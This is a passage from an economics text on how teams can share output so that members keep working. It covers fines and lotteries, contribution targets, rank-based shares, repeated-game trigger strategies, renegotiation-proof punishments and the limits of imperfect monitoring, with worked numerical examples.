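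An employer or other outsider that can see only uncertain outcomes may do better with graded incentives than with a single cutoff. *Contracts for Teams Under Imperfect Observability* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2024) shows that, under the best contract in this case, an agent's incentive pay depends on its own productivity and on how much its work complements that of other productive agents. An agent that makes several strong colleagues more effective should therefore have more at stake than its own output would suggest.

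### Random fines instead of an outsider

A team of agents that dislike risk does not need the outsider. Under the contract described earlier, one randomly chosen agent pays a fine when the result falls short, which the others share. Rasmusen calls this a "scapegoat" contract and compares it with a "massacre" contract, in which everyone pays except one randomly chosen agent, who receives the whole result and all the fines.

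Suppose the fine is 60 and one agent in the effort game shirks, so the result is 120. Under the scapegoat contract, each agent has a one in three chance of losing 60 and otherwise receives 90. Under the massacre contract, each has a two in three chance of losing 60 and otherwise receives 240. Both lotteries are worth 40 on average. An agent that works gains 30 for certain, so it will work only if it prefers that to the lottery.

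The massacre lottery is riskier, so it deters even less risk-averse agents. With these numbers and the type of risk aversion Rasmusen assumes, it works with only about a quarter of the risk aversion that the scapegoat lottery requires. He proves that if any budget-balanced contract can produce efficient effort in his model, the massacre contract can.

If the agents see a low result before they draw the lottery, they would all prefer to cancel it and divide the result without risk. Rasmusen suggests drawing it immediately or, if the result takes time to appear, before anyone knows the result. Once the scapegoat is known, the others have a reason to insist on the fine. Agents that expect everyone to have worked do not expect to be fined, so they have no reason to object to an early draw.

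These contracts avoid the problem of an outsider who wants the team to fail. But they have the same weakness when luck affects the result, because a team that worked hard may still have to carry out the lottery. Massacres are then especially costly, and Rasmusen accepts that their advantage might disappear. There may also be equilibria in which agents make too little effort, so the fines can support good behaviour only if the team expects it.

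### A target for contributions

Some jobs have a built-in penalty for falling short. If the effort game's result were 180 when all three agents worked and zero otherwise, equal shares would be enough to make it an equilibrium for all three to work, without any outsider collecting anything, because the result would fall to zero if any one of them didn't work.

Money works the same way when a project has a fixed cost. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, study a group that wants a streetlight. Each member contributes as much as they like. If the contributions cover the cost, the group builds the light. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back.

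Suppose A, B and C can build a joint facility for 150 or build separately for 40, 60 and 100, and no two of them can build as a pair. Any contributions that add up to 150 are an equilibrium if nobody pays more than their stand-alone cost. An agent that gives less stops the project and loses its saving, and one that gives more gains nothing. Because of the refund, an agent gets its money back if the others give too little.

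These equilibria include equal savings, the split in proportion to stand-alone cost, the Shapley value and the nucleolus from the original cost table. They also include A paying 0, B paying 50 and C paying 100. Across the equilibria, A pays from 0 to 40, B from 10 to 60 and C from 50 to 100, and each would like to pay less and have the others make up the difference. If A offers 20, B 35 and C 80, the total is 135, which falls short of the 150 needed, and they lose the saving of 50.

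A fair split is much more useful here than in the effort game. If the agents agree beforehand on equal savings and each expects the others to keep to the agreement, the target ensures that none can gain by paying less. The agents still have to choose the split themselves.

Agents may also contribute nothing. If two agents each value a light at 0.6 and it costs 1, it is an equilibrium for both to give nothing, since neither would pay the full cost alone. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out by assuming that nobody gives more than the light is worth to them, even by mistake, and that agents allow for small mistakes by others. An agent then knows that the other will give at most 0.6, so a contribution below 0.4 can never complete the project. Giving a little more costs nothing if the project fails and may make it succeed. With these assumptions, the remaining equilibria are exactly the core, though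 this is a lot of reasoning to expect from people who contribute only once.

The result also assumes that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else. An agent that is unsure may give less and accept some risk that the project fails. Bagnoli and Lipman expect a little uncertainty to do little harm when the project is a single light, but more uncertainty could leave the project short of money.

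A target works less well if the project can be partly built. Suppose two people each value one light at 1 and a second light at 0.7 more, and the lights cost 1 and 1.3. Both lights are worth building, but together they cost 2.3, so one person must pay at least 1.15. That person gains by withdrawing 1, because they lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to them. The group can avoid this by collecting in stages, with a separate target for each light.

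*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) removes the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. If the project fails because too few agents agree to contribute, an entrepreneur pays those who did agree. Suppose a project costs 90 and is worth 60 to each of three agents. The entrepreneur offers to build it if all three agree to pay 35. If anyone refuses, those who agreed receive 5 each. An agent that agrees gets 25 if both others agree and 5 otherwise, while an agent that refuses always gets 0. Everyone should therefore agree whatever they expect the others to do, and the entrepreneur makes a profit of 15.

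Unlike the outsider who collects a penalty, this entrepreneur loses money when the project fails. The risk is considerable if the entrepreneur doesn't know how much the agents value the project. In one of Tabarrok's examples, valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the project itself costs nothing. With many agents, the most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time.

These contracts require a way to check that agents have paid. An agent can't promise to work hard instead of paying if nobody can verify the work.

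### Choosing a repair

Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer (2014), in *How to share it out*, study teams that can rank their members' efforts with some error, as law and accounting partnerships may do when they award bonuses. They show that shares based on even this imperfect ranking can lead to efficient effort while still dividing the whole result. The shares can also lead a partner who knows a project's profitability to report it truthfully to the others.

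In the effort game, suppose the agent ranked last gets nothing and the other two divide the result equally. If all three work equally hard, the ranking is random, and each receives 60 on average. If one shirks, the result is 120, and the shirker gets 60 unless it ranks last. If it ranks last at least half the time, its expected payment is no more than 30, so it can't gain by shirking. Pure chance would put it last a third of the time, and if the team can also fine the last agent heavily enough, any ranking that puts a shirker last more often than that is enough to deter shirking. However, as with the fixed reimbursement, agents with equal expected payoffs can end up with very unequal actual ones. When all three work, the agent ranked last gets nothing for an effort of 30, while each of the others receives 90, which leaves 60 after subtracting its effort.

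Agents may also be able to see what earlier agents did, even if they couldn't prove it in court. Gershkov and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Strausz that a team can achieve efficient effort if its members work in sequence and observe those before them. In the effort game, for example, A could work first, then B, then C, and the team could give the first 60 of the result to A, the next 60 to B and the last 60 to C.

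C works if A and B have worked, because it then receives 60 for an effort of 30. If either has shirked, C can't bring the result above 120 and would receive nothing, so it shirks too. B therefore has to work if it wants to be paid, and so does A. If one agent shirks, every later agent shirks too, so the result shows who shirked first.

| What the team can observe | Possible repair | Main drawback |
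|---|---|---|
| Each agent's effort, with proof | Pay each agent for its own work | Measuring effort may be expensive |
| A rough ranking of efforts | Give larger shares to higher ranks | Agents that all worked receive different amounts |
| What earlier agents did | Work in sequence, with pay that depends on how far the team gets | The work takes longer and must suit a fixed order |
| A receipt, but not the search | Pay one buyer a fixed amount, with or without a bonus | The buyer's actual cost depends on luck |
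| Only the joint result, with little luck | Pay an outsider if the result falls short | The outsider gains from failure, and all shirking remains an equilibrium |
| Only the joint result, with little luck and no outsider | Fine agents at random | It works only on agents that dislike risk and can pay |
| Payments towards a fixed cost | Set a target and refund everyone if the team misses it | Agents may disagree about who pays what |

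Working in sequence, if the job allows it, is worth trying before any of the penalties. In the effort game, it requires no outsider or fines. It also means that all three agents shirking is no longer a stable outcome, because A knows that B and C will work if A does.

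## Which splits repeated work can sustain

All of these repairs have to work within a single job. A team that expects to do more jobs together can also deter shirking by threatening to stop future work. How strongly this threat deters an agent depends on how much that agent would lose, which depends on its share.

### The smallest share that keeps an agent working

Suppose A, B and C play the effort game round after round and can see who worked. Each follows a trigger strategy: it works until someone shirks, and then never works again. An agent with share *s*, below one half, gets 180*s* − 30 in every round if it keeps working. If it shirks, it gets 120*s* in that round, because the other two are still working, and nothing afterwards. It therefore keeps working if

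(180*s* − 30) / (1 − δ) ≥ 120*s*.

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

60*s* + δ × 120*s* ≥ 30, or *s* ≥ 1/(2 + 4δ).

Here 60*s* is the agent's share of what it adds, and 120*s* is its share of what the other two add. In a single round, the agent's choice affects only its own contribution, but in a repeated game it also affects whether the others work later.

| δ | Smallest share that keeps an agent working | Largest share one agent can then have |
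|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 17.9% | 64.3% |
| Near 1 | Just over 16.7% | Just under 66.7% |

When δ is 0.25, only the equal split keeps all three agents working. When δ is 0.5, any split that gives each agent at least 25 percent does. A could take half and leave a quarter each for B and C, which makes A 60 better off per round and the others 15 each. When δ is near 1, each agent needs only a little more than a sixth, the share that just offsets the effort it puts in. Repetition makes more splits sustainable but doesn't ensure that the team picks a fair one.

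In the last three rows, one agent can have more than half. That agent gains by working even if the others have stopped, so it wouldn't carry out the threat to stop. Such splits need a different punishment.

If effort costs everyone the same, the equal split keeps everyone working at a lower δ than any other split can. This is because the agent with the smallest share is the first to stop working as δ falls, and equal shares make the smallest share as large as possible. If costs differ, unequal shares can do better. Suppose effort costs A 25, B 30 and C 35. Shares in proportion to these costs keep everyone working down to a δ of 0.25, but with equal shares C stops working once δ falls below 0.375.

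In a team of *n* agents with equal shares, each is 30 better off per round if all of them work. One that shirks gets 60(*n* − 1)/*n* once. The trigger strategy holds if

δ ≥ (*n* − 2) / (2(*n* − 1)).

This threshold is 0.25 for three agents, 0.33 for four, 0.44 for ten and 0.49 for a hundred. It never reaches one half, because shirking can at most double an agent's payoff for one round. Cooperation is therefore not much harder to sustain in a large team than in a small one, provided that everyone notices when a single agent shirks. They are much less likely to notice if they see only a joint result that also depends on luck.

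Repetition also sustains the business partnership that broke down when a fifth partner joined. If all five work, each is 6,100 better off. A partner who shirks gets 6,400 once but loses 6,100 in every later round. A δ of 0.05 is enough to keep them all working.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone had published a proof. An agent's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. For any feasible list of average payoffs that gives every agent more than its reservation value, the endlessly repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those payoffs if δ is close enough to 1. The theorem assumes that the agents can observe one another's past actions.

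A Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, ask when threats are credible, meaning that no agent would gain by backing out of a punishment when it is due. One way to make threats credible, which they credit to James Friedman, is to return to an equilibrium of the one-shot game after any deviation. The trigger strategy does this in the effort game, because all three agents shirking is an equilibrium of a single round.

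Friedman's method works only if every agent prefers the agreement to that one-shot equilibrium. Suppose A's share is 60 percent and B's and C's are 20 percent each. If all three work, B's net gain is 6 per round. In the one-shot equilibrium, A works alone and B gets 12 for doing nothing, so returning to it would reward B for shirking.

Fudenberg and Maskin use harsher punishments for a limited time. In this example, all three could stop working for four rounds after anyone shirks, restarting the four rounds if anyone works early. At a δ of 0.9, B gains 18 by shirking but then loses 6 in each of four rounds, a total loss worth 18.6 at the time of shirking. A could earn 6 by working during the stoppage, but that would delay the return to normal work, when A is 78 better off per round. The threat is therefore credible, and a 60/20/20 split can last.

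With two agents, credible threats can support everything the folk theorem allows. With three or more, Fudenberg and Maskin add a condition called full dimensionality, which in effect means that the team can change one agent's payoff independently of the others'. The team can then reward the agents that carry out a punishment. The effort game meets this condition because each agent bears its own effort.

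They also show what can go wrong without it. Three players each choose one of two options, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. But that leaves the two of them with 0 as well, and no credible equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4 on average, however patient they are.

The folk theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. A patient team could work in one round out of ten and shirk in the other nine, with a threat to stop working for good if anyone shirks in a round meant for work. All three shirking in every round is an equilibrium at any δ, because if B and C will shirk whatever A does, A loses 10 by working and gains nothing later.

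Patient agents still have good reason to try working. Suppose A has an equal share and thinks that B and C will either both follow the trigger strategy or both shirk forever. A does better by working in the first round if the probability that they follow the trigger strategy is at least (1 − δ)/(3δ). This threshold is one third when δ is 0.5 and only about 4 percent when δ is 0.9, because A risks losing 10 once for the chance of gaining 30 in every later round.

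### Negotiating over several rounds

Since repetition leaves so many splits open, the agents may have to bargain over them. In a single round of bargaining, whoever makes the final offer can take almost everything. Negotiation with repeated offers gives a more even result. Suppose A and B want to divide the 30 they can save as a pair. A makes an offer, and if B refuses, B makes the next one a round later. They alternate until one accepts.

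Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that this game has only one equilibrium with credible threats. If both agents have the same δ, the first proposer keeps 30/(1 + δ), and the other agent accepts at once. To see why, let *x* be what a proposer keeps. The other agent could refuse and keep *x* one round later, which is worth δ*x* now. The proposer has to offer that much, so 30 − *x* = δ*x*. The proposer keeps 20 when δ is 0.5 and 15.79 when δ is 0.9.

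Agents tend towards an equal split of the saving when they are equally patient, but not otherwise. If A has a δ of 0.9 and B has a δ of 0.5, A gets 27.27 when it proposes first and 24.55 when B does. An agent that badly needs a deal this month will usually get a smaller share.

### A known last round

Suppose the agents know that they will play the effort game exactly ten times. Nothing follows the tenth round, so all three shirk in it. Nothing they do in the ninth can change that, so they shirk in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each agent misses out on the 300 it could have gained over the ten rounds. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, treats this failure of repetition as the chainstore paradox.

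The reasoning depends on the agents knowing which round is last. A hundred rounds with a known end are not enough to sustain equal shares. If the game ends at random, a 25 percent chance of another round after each one is just enough among otherwise patient agents, even though they then play only 1.33 rounds on average.

It also depends on the one-shot game having a single equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin point to work by Benoît and Krishna and by Friedman on games with several equilibria, where even a limited number of repetitions can support cooperation. Suppose the tenth and last job yields 180 if all three agents work and nothing otherwise. With equal shares, all working and all shirking are then both equilibria. The agents can agree to work on the last job only if everyone has worked on the first nine. An agent that shirks in the ninth round gains 10 and loses 30 in the tenth, so it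 will work in the ninth if δ is at least one third. A team with a fixed end date may therefore do well to save a job that needs everyone for last.

A small doubt about the other agents can also prevent unravelling. Suppose each agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that any other agent follows the trigger strategy regardless of its own interest. There is then a 1 percent chance that both of the others do, in which case working brings 30 in every remaining round. Fudenberg and Maskin's argument, applied to the effort game without discounting, shows that self-interested agents can keep working as long as at least 167 rounds remain, which covers at least the first 834 rounds of a 1,000-round project. If the chance is only 1 percent per agent, the argument shows this only when at least 16,667 rounds remain.

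Doubt about whether other agents are rational doesn't ensure a fair split either. Fudenberg and Maskin show that varying the kind of irrational behaviour agents suspect can support the same wide range of outcomes as in an endless game.

### Punishments that hurt everyone

When a trigger strategy takes effect, the innocent agents suffer as much as the shirker. With equal shares, all three get 0 instead of 30. After A shirks once, everyone would gain by forgiving A and going back to work. But if A expects to be forgiven, the threat no longer deters it from shirking.

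Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, study this problem for two players. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players into a situation that both of them like less than another situation the same equilibrium could lead to. The trigger strategy fails this test, because both would rather return to working than go on shirking. For sufficiently patient players, an agreement passes if each player faces a punishment with two properties:

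- The punished player gets less than its normal payoff, even if it responds as well as it can.
- The other player gets at least its normal payoff.

Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistake in the proof and corrected it, and the conditions still hold.

For example, suppose two agents split the result equally, each adds 60 by working, and working costs 40. Each is 20 better off if both work, and an agent that shirks while the other works gets 30. If B shirks, it has to work alone in the next round while A rests. A gets 30 in that round instead of 20, so it has no reason to forgive B early. B gets −10, and if it refuses to work, it still owes the penance in the following round. As long as δ is at least one third, B won't shirk, and would accept the penance if it did. This punishment, which A has no wish to cancel, requires no more patience than the trigger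 strategy.

This doesn't work if one agent gains too much from the joint result. Suppose each agent's effort costs 30 and A and B split the result 60/40. If both work, A is 42 better off, which is more than it gets from any other combination, so it loses by punishing B. While A works, B gets 18 by working and 24 by shirking, so B has an incentive to test whether A will actually punish it.

Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that almost every two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that passes the test when δ is close enough to 1. But "efficient" means only that no other outcome is better for both players. In the 60/40 team, A working and B shirking in every round is efficient in this sense, even though it leaves A better off by 6 and B by 24, half the total they could have had.

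With three agents, making A work alone after it shirks fails as a punishment, because B and C get 20 each, less than their usual 30, and all three would rather skip the punishment. The team can instead have A and B work for a round while C rests. A then gets only 10, and C gets 40, more than usual, so C will veto any early return to normal. This deters shirking when δ is at least 0.5, provided the team treats any later shirker the same way. But B also gets only 10, although it did nothing wrong.

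Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, find the same pattern more generally. If all agents behave alike after every history, as they do with a trigger strategy, they all want to abandon the punishment together, so the threat is usually not credible. Punishments that treat agents differently can be credible, because they give someone a reason to continue the punishment.

A fine paid to the other agents is a fairer way to do this. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) shows that if agents are patient and have enough money to pay each other, the repeated game has an equilibrium that passes an even stricter test of renegotiation.

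Agents that don't take part in renegotiation have less protection. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2025) considers a group of insiders that keeps revising the agreement. The group's promises to outsiders can't last beyond the next revision. If A and B renegotiate every round without C, a promise of a larger share later gives C no reason to work now, so A and B have to pay C directly.

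### Coalitions that can leave in any round

In the cost table, agents can stop working, or they can leave together and pay for their own job. In a repeated game, they can leave this way in any round. This option matters most when the core is empty, as in the 60/70/120 example with three identical agents.

Suppose the agents need the job done in every round, and a pair that leaves pays 70 in each round from then on. The team can vary the shares over time, but the three agents' average payments, discounted by δ, still add up to 120, so some pair must pay at least 80 on average. That pair would pay less by leaving at once, however patient it is, so repetition alone doesn't create a stable split when the core is empty.

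A cost of leaving that comes later can fill it. Suppose the pair pays 70 in the round when it leaves but 90 in every round after that, perhaps because it loses a supplier's discount. With equal shares, the pair stays if

80 / (1 − δ) ≤ 70 + 90δ / (1 − δ),

which holds for δ of at least 0.5.

We can get the same answer from a new cost table that lists what each coalition would pay on average after leaving. A pair would pay 70(1 − δ) + 90δ, or 70 + 20δ. At a δ of 0.5 this is 80, and equal shares are the only core split. At 0.9 it is 88, and any split of the 120 that charges each agent at least 32 is in the core, so one agent could pay as much as 56. As in the effort game, equal shares become possible first as agents become more patient, and then unequal shares do too.

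Patience can also break up a team. If the pair would pay 90 on its own in the first round, while it sets up a plant, and 70 in each later round, equal shares keep the team together only when δ is at most 0.5. More patient agents leave because, for them, the later savings outweigh the initial cost.

Lehrer and Scarsini (2018), in *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games*, analyse problems in which a coalition's prospects depend on past shares and on whether it has left. They define three versions of the core, which for costs are:

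- Fair core: over time, no coalition pays more than the stand-alone costs it has in each round while the team stays together.
- Stable core: at no point can a coalition reduce its future payments by leaving for good.
- Credible core: the stable core's condition also holds after any departure, so a coalition can't threaten to form a smaller team that would itself break up.

With the later cost of 90, the fair core is empty at every δ, because a pair still in the team could always do that round's job for 70. The stable core contains equal shares for δ of at least 0.5. The pair's threat to leave is credible because its members would each pay 45 in later rounds, so neither would leave the pair to pay 60 alone. Lehrer and Scarsini prove that, in general, a threat is credible if no coalition could gain by departing from the plan once, with everyone following it afterwards.

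In one example, an odd number of agents divide a sum that any majority could take for itself. The core is empty in every round. But a coalition's potential earnings drop sharply once it leaves, so the stable core is nonempty for every δ.

The fair core can also contain a split when every single round has an empty core, if the agents' bargaining positions change between rounds. In another of Lehrer and Scarsini's examples, agents 1, 2 and 3 can earn 4 together in odd rounds, and any two of them can earn 3. Agent 4 adds nothing. In even rounds, agents 1 and 4 swap roles. Suppose agents 2 and 3 get 1.5 each in every round, and the remaining 1 goes to agent 1 in odd rounds and agent 4 in even rounds. In an odd round, agents 1 and 2 get 2.5 in total but could earn 3 as a pair. But over two rounds they get 4 and could still earn only 3 as a pair, because agent 1 adds nothing in the second. If the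 agents are patient, no coalition could earn significantly more on its own than it gets from this split.

### Aumann's link between repetition and the core

Lehrer and Scarsini start from a cooperative game and repeat it. Robert Aumann's *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959, reprinted in 2025) had already connected cooperative and noncooperative game theory by starting from a noncooperative game. It uses strong equilibrium, a set of strategies such that no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies while the other agents keep theirs.

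*Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) restates the theorem that the payoffs from strong equilibria of the endlessly repeated game are exactly the "acceptable" payoffs of the one-shot game. A payoff is acceptable if, for every coalition, the other agents can prevent its members from all doing better. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) shows that these payoffs form a version of the core. Agents that could gain by deviating today fear later retaliation, so only a coalition that could keep its gain despite retaliation would deviate. Payoffs here are long-run averages, so the theorem describes agents with unlimited patience.

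In the effort game, every split that gives each agent more than a sixth passes this test. If two agents deviate, the third can stop working, and then the two can't both do better than before. Coalitions therefore don't reduce the range of splits that very patient agents can sustain.

In the 60/70/120 example, a pair that leaves pays 70 whatever the third agent does, so retaliation has no effect and no split is acceptable. Aumann also found that some games have no acceptable outcome.

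Ali and Liu object that strong equilibrium lets a deviating coalition commit itself to a long-term plan, even one that its members would later abandon. In their model, a coalition that deviates in one round cannot make such a commitment. They illustrate this with three people who choose each month which two of them will share a room. Ann prefers Bella to Carol, Bella prefers Carol to Ann, and Carol prefers Ann to Bella. Each gets 3 from her favourite, 2 from the other and 1 if she is left out. If they chose for only one month, no arrangement would be stable. For example, if Ann and Bella shared, Bella and Carol would both rather share with each other.

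Ann and Bella can stay together over many months. If Bella moves in with Carol, Ann and Carol share from the next month on and leave Bella out. By moving, Bella would get 3 once and 1 in each later month instead of 2 every month, so she stays if δ is at least one half. Similar threats deter departures from the new arrangement.

The same idea can sustain equal shares in the 60/70/120 example, even if a pair can always do the job for 70. Suppose that after a pair leaves for a round, the member that paid more of the 70 pays 60 in every later round, while the other two pay 30 each. That member paid at least 35 when it left, so it saved at most 5, and it loses 20 in every later round.

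An agent that has to pay 60 might try to leave with one that pays 30. If the first agent still pays at least 60 of their joint cost of 70, it gains nothing by leaving. If it pays less, its partner pays more than 10, and the team can charge the partner 60 from then on. This deters the partner if δ is at least 0.4.

These threats work only if the team can see how the pair divided its costs. Ali and Liu show that secret payments between members of a coalition can undermine such schemes, because the members then act as one. In this example, a pair with secret payments can pay 70 in every round and share the saving however it likes, so the team can't hold together.

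In repeated hiring, firms and workers can sustain a wide range of wages if everyone can see past wages. If only the employer and employee know them, the range shrinks to the core of a single round. Making wages public helps workers hold out for more than competition would give them when workers are plentiful, and helps firms keep pay down when workers are scarce.

### When today's shares are tomorrow's resources

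In the effort game, the shares in one round don't change what the team can produce in the next. In many organisations they do, because agents reinvest what they receive. An unequal split can then make everyone poorer later and still pass a test of stability. In one of Lehrer and Scarsini's examples, giving the whole first result to one agent prevents all later production, but the arrangement is in the fair core because no smaller coalition could have produced anything.

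In *Non Myopic Collaborators (nearly) Get Their Way*, Zick, Bachrach and colleagues study whether self-interest is enough to prevent such damage. Their example is a software company whose departments use their budgets to make products, then pool the revenue to fund the next round of budgets. Each department wants a large budget but also needs the others to have enough to work with.

Suppose two agents with resources *x* and *y* together produce 3√(*xy*) in the next round. An equal split of 100 gives them 50 each, and they then produce 150. With equal splits, the total grows by half every round, as fast as possible. If agent 1 takes 80 percent of the 100, the next total is only 120.

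If agent 1 could set the shares, it would take everything in the last round. In the round before, a share *p* gives it *p* of the current total and makes the next total 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as large, all of which it will take. The sum of the two is largest when *p* is 65.8 percent. In general, if each euro in the next total is worth *m* to agent 1 over all the rounds that remain, its best share now is

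*p* = ½ + 1 / (2√(1 + 9*m*²)).

Since *m* grows with the number of rounds left, the best share falls towards one half.

| Rounds left, including this one | Agent 1's preferred share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 65.8% |
| 3 | 57.9% |
| 4 | 54.5% |
| 5 | 52.8% |
| 10 | 50.3% |

Agent 2 would make the corresponding choices in its own favour. The two agents hardly disagree with ten rounds to go, but they disagree about everything in the last round.

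Zick and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that multiplying all resources by some factor multiplies output by that factor to the power *k*, where *k* is at least 1, and that output is zero if any agent has no resources. Under further conditions, including that an agent's income doesn't fall over time, the shares that agent would choose in any round approach those best for the team as the number of remaining rounds grows. They also give examples in which patient agents reach the best split by negotiating directly or by reporting private information to a mechanism that sets the shares.

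The two interests never coincide exactly when the agents can foresee the end of their work. At the team's best split, a slightly larger share for one agent barely affects growth. If agent 1 takes 51 percent instead of 50, the next total falls by only 0.02 percent, so agent 1 can always gain a little by taking more.

The result also fails if the team's output shrinks. Suppose the agents produce only 1.5√(*xy*), so the total falls by a quarter in every round even with equal shares. Agent 1's preferred share then never gets below 64 percent, however many rounds remain, because too little of what it leaves for agent 2 comes back to it. Impatience has the same effect. In the growing team, an agent with a δ of 0.5 also takes 64 percent in every round of an endless project.

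The result also doesn't hold if only the total amount of resources matters and not who has them, because agent 1 can then take everything without reducing later output.

Zick and colleagues find that if *k* is less than 1, agents stay selfish however far ahead they look. Suppose output is proportional to the fourth root of *xy* rather than its square root, so that with fixed shares it grows with the square root of the team's total resources. If equal shares would keep output steady at 100 per round, each agent would get 50. A far-sighted agent 1 would instead take 75 percent. Output would then settle at 86.6 per round, with 65 going to agent 1 and 21.7 to agent 2.

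## When only the joint result can be seen

When a team works together repeatedly, the threats that sustain cooperation depend on the agents seeing who worked. Often they see only a joint result, such as a sales figure or a finished product, and luck also affects that result.

Suppose that in each round of the effort game the team now either earns 210 or loses 90. The chance of a loss is 10 percent if all three agents work, 30 percent if one shirks, 50 percent if two shirk and 70 percent if all three do. The average results are the same as before, so with equal shares each agent still averages 30 when all work, and a lone shirker still averages 40.

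A bad result is three times as likely when one agent shirks, but it doesn't prove that anyone shirked. A team that always works has a 65 percent chance of at least one bad result in ten rounds. If the agents excuse every bad result as bad luck, each gains 10 a round by shirking. To deter shirking, they have to stop working after some bad results, even though they all know that in an equilibrium where everyone works, every bad result is bad luck.

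Stopping for good after the first bad result is a costly way to do this. At a δ of 0.9, it leaves each agent with an average of 15.8 a round instead of 30. (Averages here weight each round by δ, so they are the constant payoff that would be worth the same.)

### The cost of punishing everyone

The team can do better by punishing only as much as it needs to deter shirking. Shirking gains an agent 10 and raises the chance of a bad result by 20 percentage points. A bad result must therefore lower each agent's later payoffs by 50, because 20 percent of 50 is 10. When everyone works, a bad result still occurs in 10 percent of rounds, so the punishment lowers each agent's average payoff by 5 a round, to 25.

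In general, if *L* is how many times likelier a bad result is after one agent shirks,

best payoff = cooperative payoff − temptation / (*L* − 1),

where the temptation is what an agent gains in one round by shirking. Here it is 30 − 10/(3 − 1) = 25. Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce published a formula of this kind in 1991 for teams that punish everyone together.

At a δ of 0.9, the agents can set the loss from a bad result at exactly 50 by holding a lottery after it, with a 22 percent chance that they all stop for good. A simpler rule is to stop for three rounds after every bad result, which gives 24.1. Two rounds would be too few to deter shirking.

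| Chance of a bad result if one agent shirks | *L* | Best payoff per agent | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 26.7 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 3 | 25 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 2 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 10 | 0.95 |

The chance of a bad result when everyone works is 10 percent in every row. The less a bad result reveals about whether someone shirked, the larger the punishment has to be, and a hard-working team is still punished just as often. If *L* is 4/3 or less, the punishments use up the whole gain from working together.

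With only two possible results, patience beyond the minimum doesn't reduce the loss. A higher δ increases the loss from a long stoppage, so a shorter or rarer one is enough, but it must still reduce payoffs by 50, and agents still risk it in one round in ten. In the 30 percent case, the best payoff is 25 whether δ is 0.7 or 0.99.

### A partnership that never reaches efficiency

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) shows how persistent this inefficiency can be. Two partners each choose an amount of effort. Their project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of the two efforts, capped at 1, and success is worth 1 to each partner. Suppose an effort of *a* costs 2.8*a*².

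| | Effort per partner | Chance of success | Payoff per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of a single round | 0.18 | 36% | 0.268 |
| Best repeated equilibrium | 0.50 | 100% | 0.300 |
| Efficient effort | 0.36 | 71% | 0.357 |

In the best repeated equilibrium, the partners work too hard. Because they make success certain, a failure would prove that one of them had cut back, and they would then return permanently to the single-round effort. They therefore never punish bad luck, but the extra effort uses up most of the possible gain. This equilibrium also requires a δ of about 0.98. No equilibrium gives the partners a higher average payoff at any δ below 1, and if the 2.8 were 3 or more, repetition would add nothing.

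The loss disappears only if the partners don't discount the future. Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, proves that agents who care only about their long-run average can sustain efficient effort even if they never see one another's actions. They can wait until the record is long enough to distinguish shirking from bad luck. Over 1,000 rounds of the effort game, a team that works expects about 100 bad results and a team with one constant shirker expects about 300, a difference that is very unlikely to arise by chance. But achievable payoffs jump at a δ of exactly 1, so the result doesn't show what a team with a δ of 0.999 can achieve.

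### Reviewing results less often

Abreu and his co-authors found that seeing results later can reduce the loss. Suppose the three agents see their results only at the end of every second round, and punish only if both were bad. Both are bad 1 percent of the time if everyone works, and 3 percent of the time if one agent shirks in one of the two rounds. *L* is still 3, but the team now bears the loss of 5 once every two rounds, which leaves each agent about 27.4 a round.

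The punishment happens a tenth as often, so it has to be ten times as large, which requires δ to be at least about 0.95. The first result also has to stay hidden until the second round is over, because an agent that knew it was good could shirk in the second round without risk.

*Partnership with Persistence* finds a related benefit of poor information in partnerships where effort has lasting effects on profits. There, imperfect monitoring lengthens the period over which today's effort affects the partners' incentives, which raises the value of the partnership.

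The team may also be able to choose what counts as a bad result. Suppose luck makes each agent's contribution vary independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30. If the agents treat any result below 120 as bad, a team whose members all work falls short 12 percent of the time and a team with one shirker 50 percent of the time, so the best payoff is 26.7. If they react only to results below 60, those chances fall to about 1 and 12 percent, and the best payoff rises to 29.1. The lower cutoff needs a δ of 0.75 instead of 0.5, because rarer punishments have to be harsher.

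Patience does help when results vary this finely, because a patient team can overlook ordinary disappointments and react only to disasters. This works only if shirking makes disasters much more likely. If most disasters have outside causes, such as a client's bankruptcy, the team mainly punishes itself for events it didn't cause.

### Results that point to someone

When the agents see only a single good-or-bad result, they can't replace stopping work with fines paid to one another. To deter all three from shirking, a bad result has to cost each of them 50, or 150 in total, but a fine that one agent pays another leaves the team's total unchanged. If A pays B after every bad result, B gains from failure and has even more reason to shirk.

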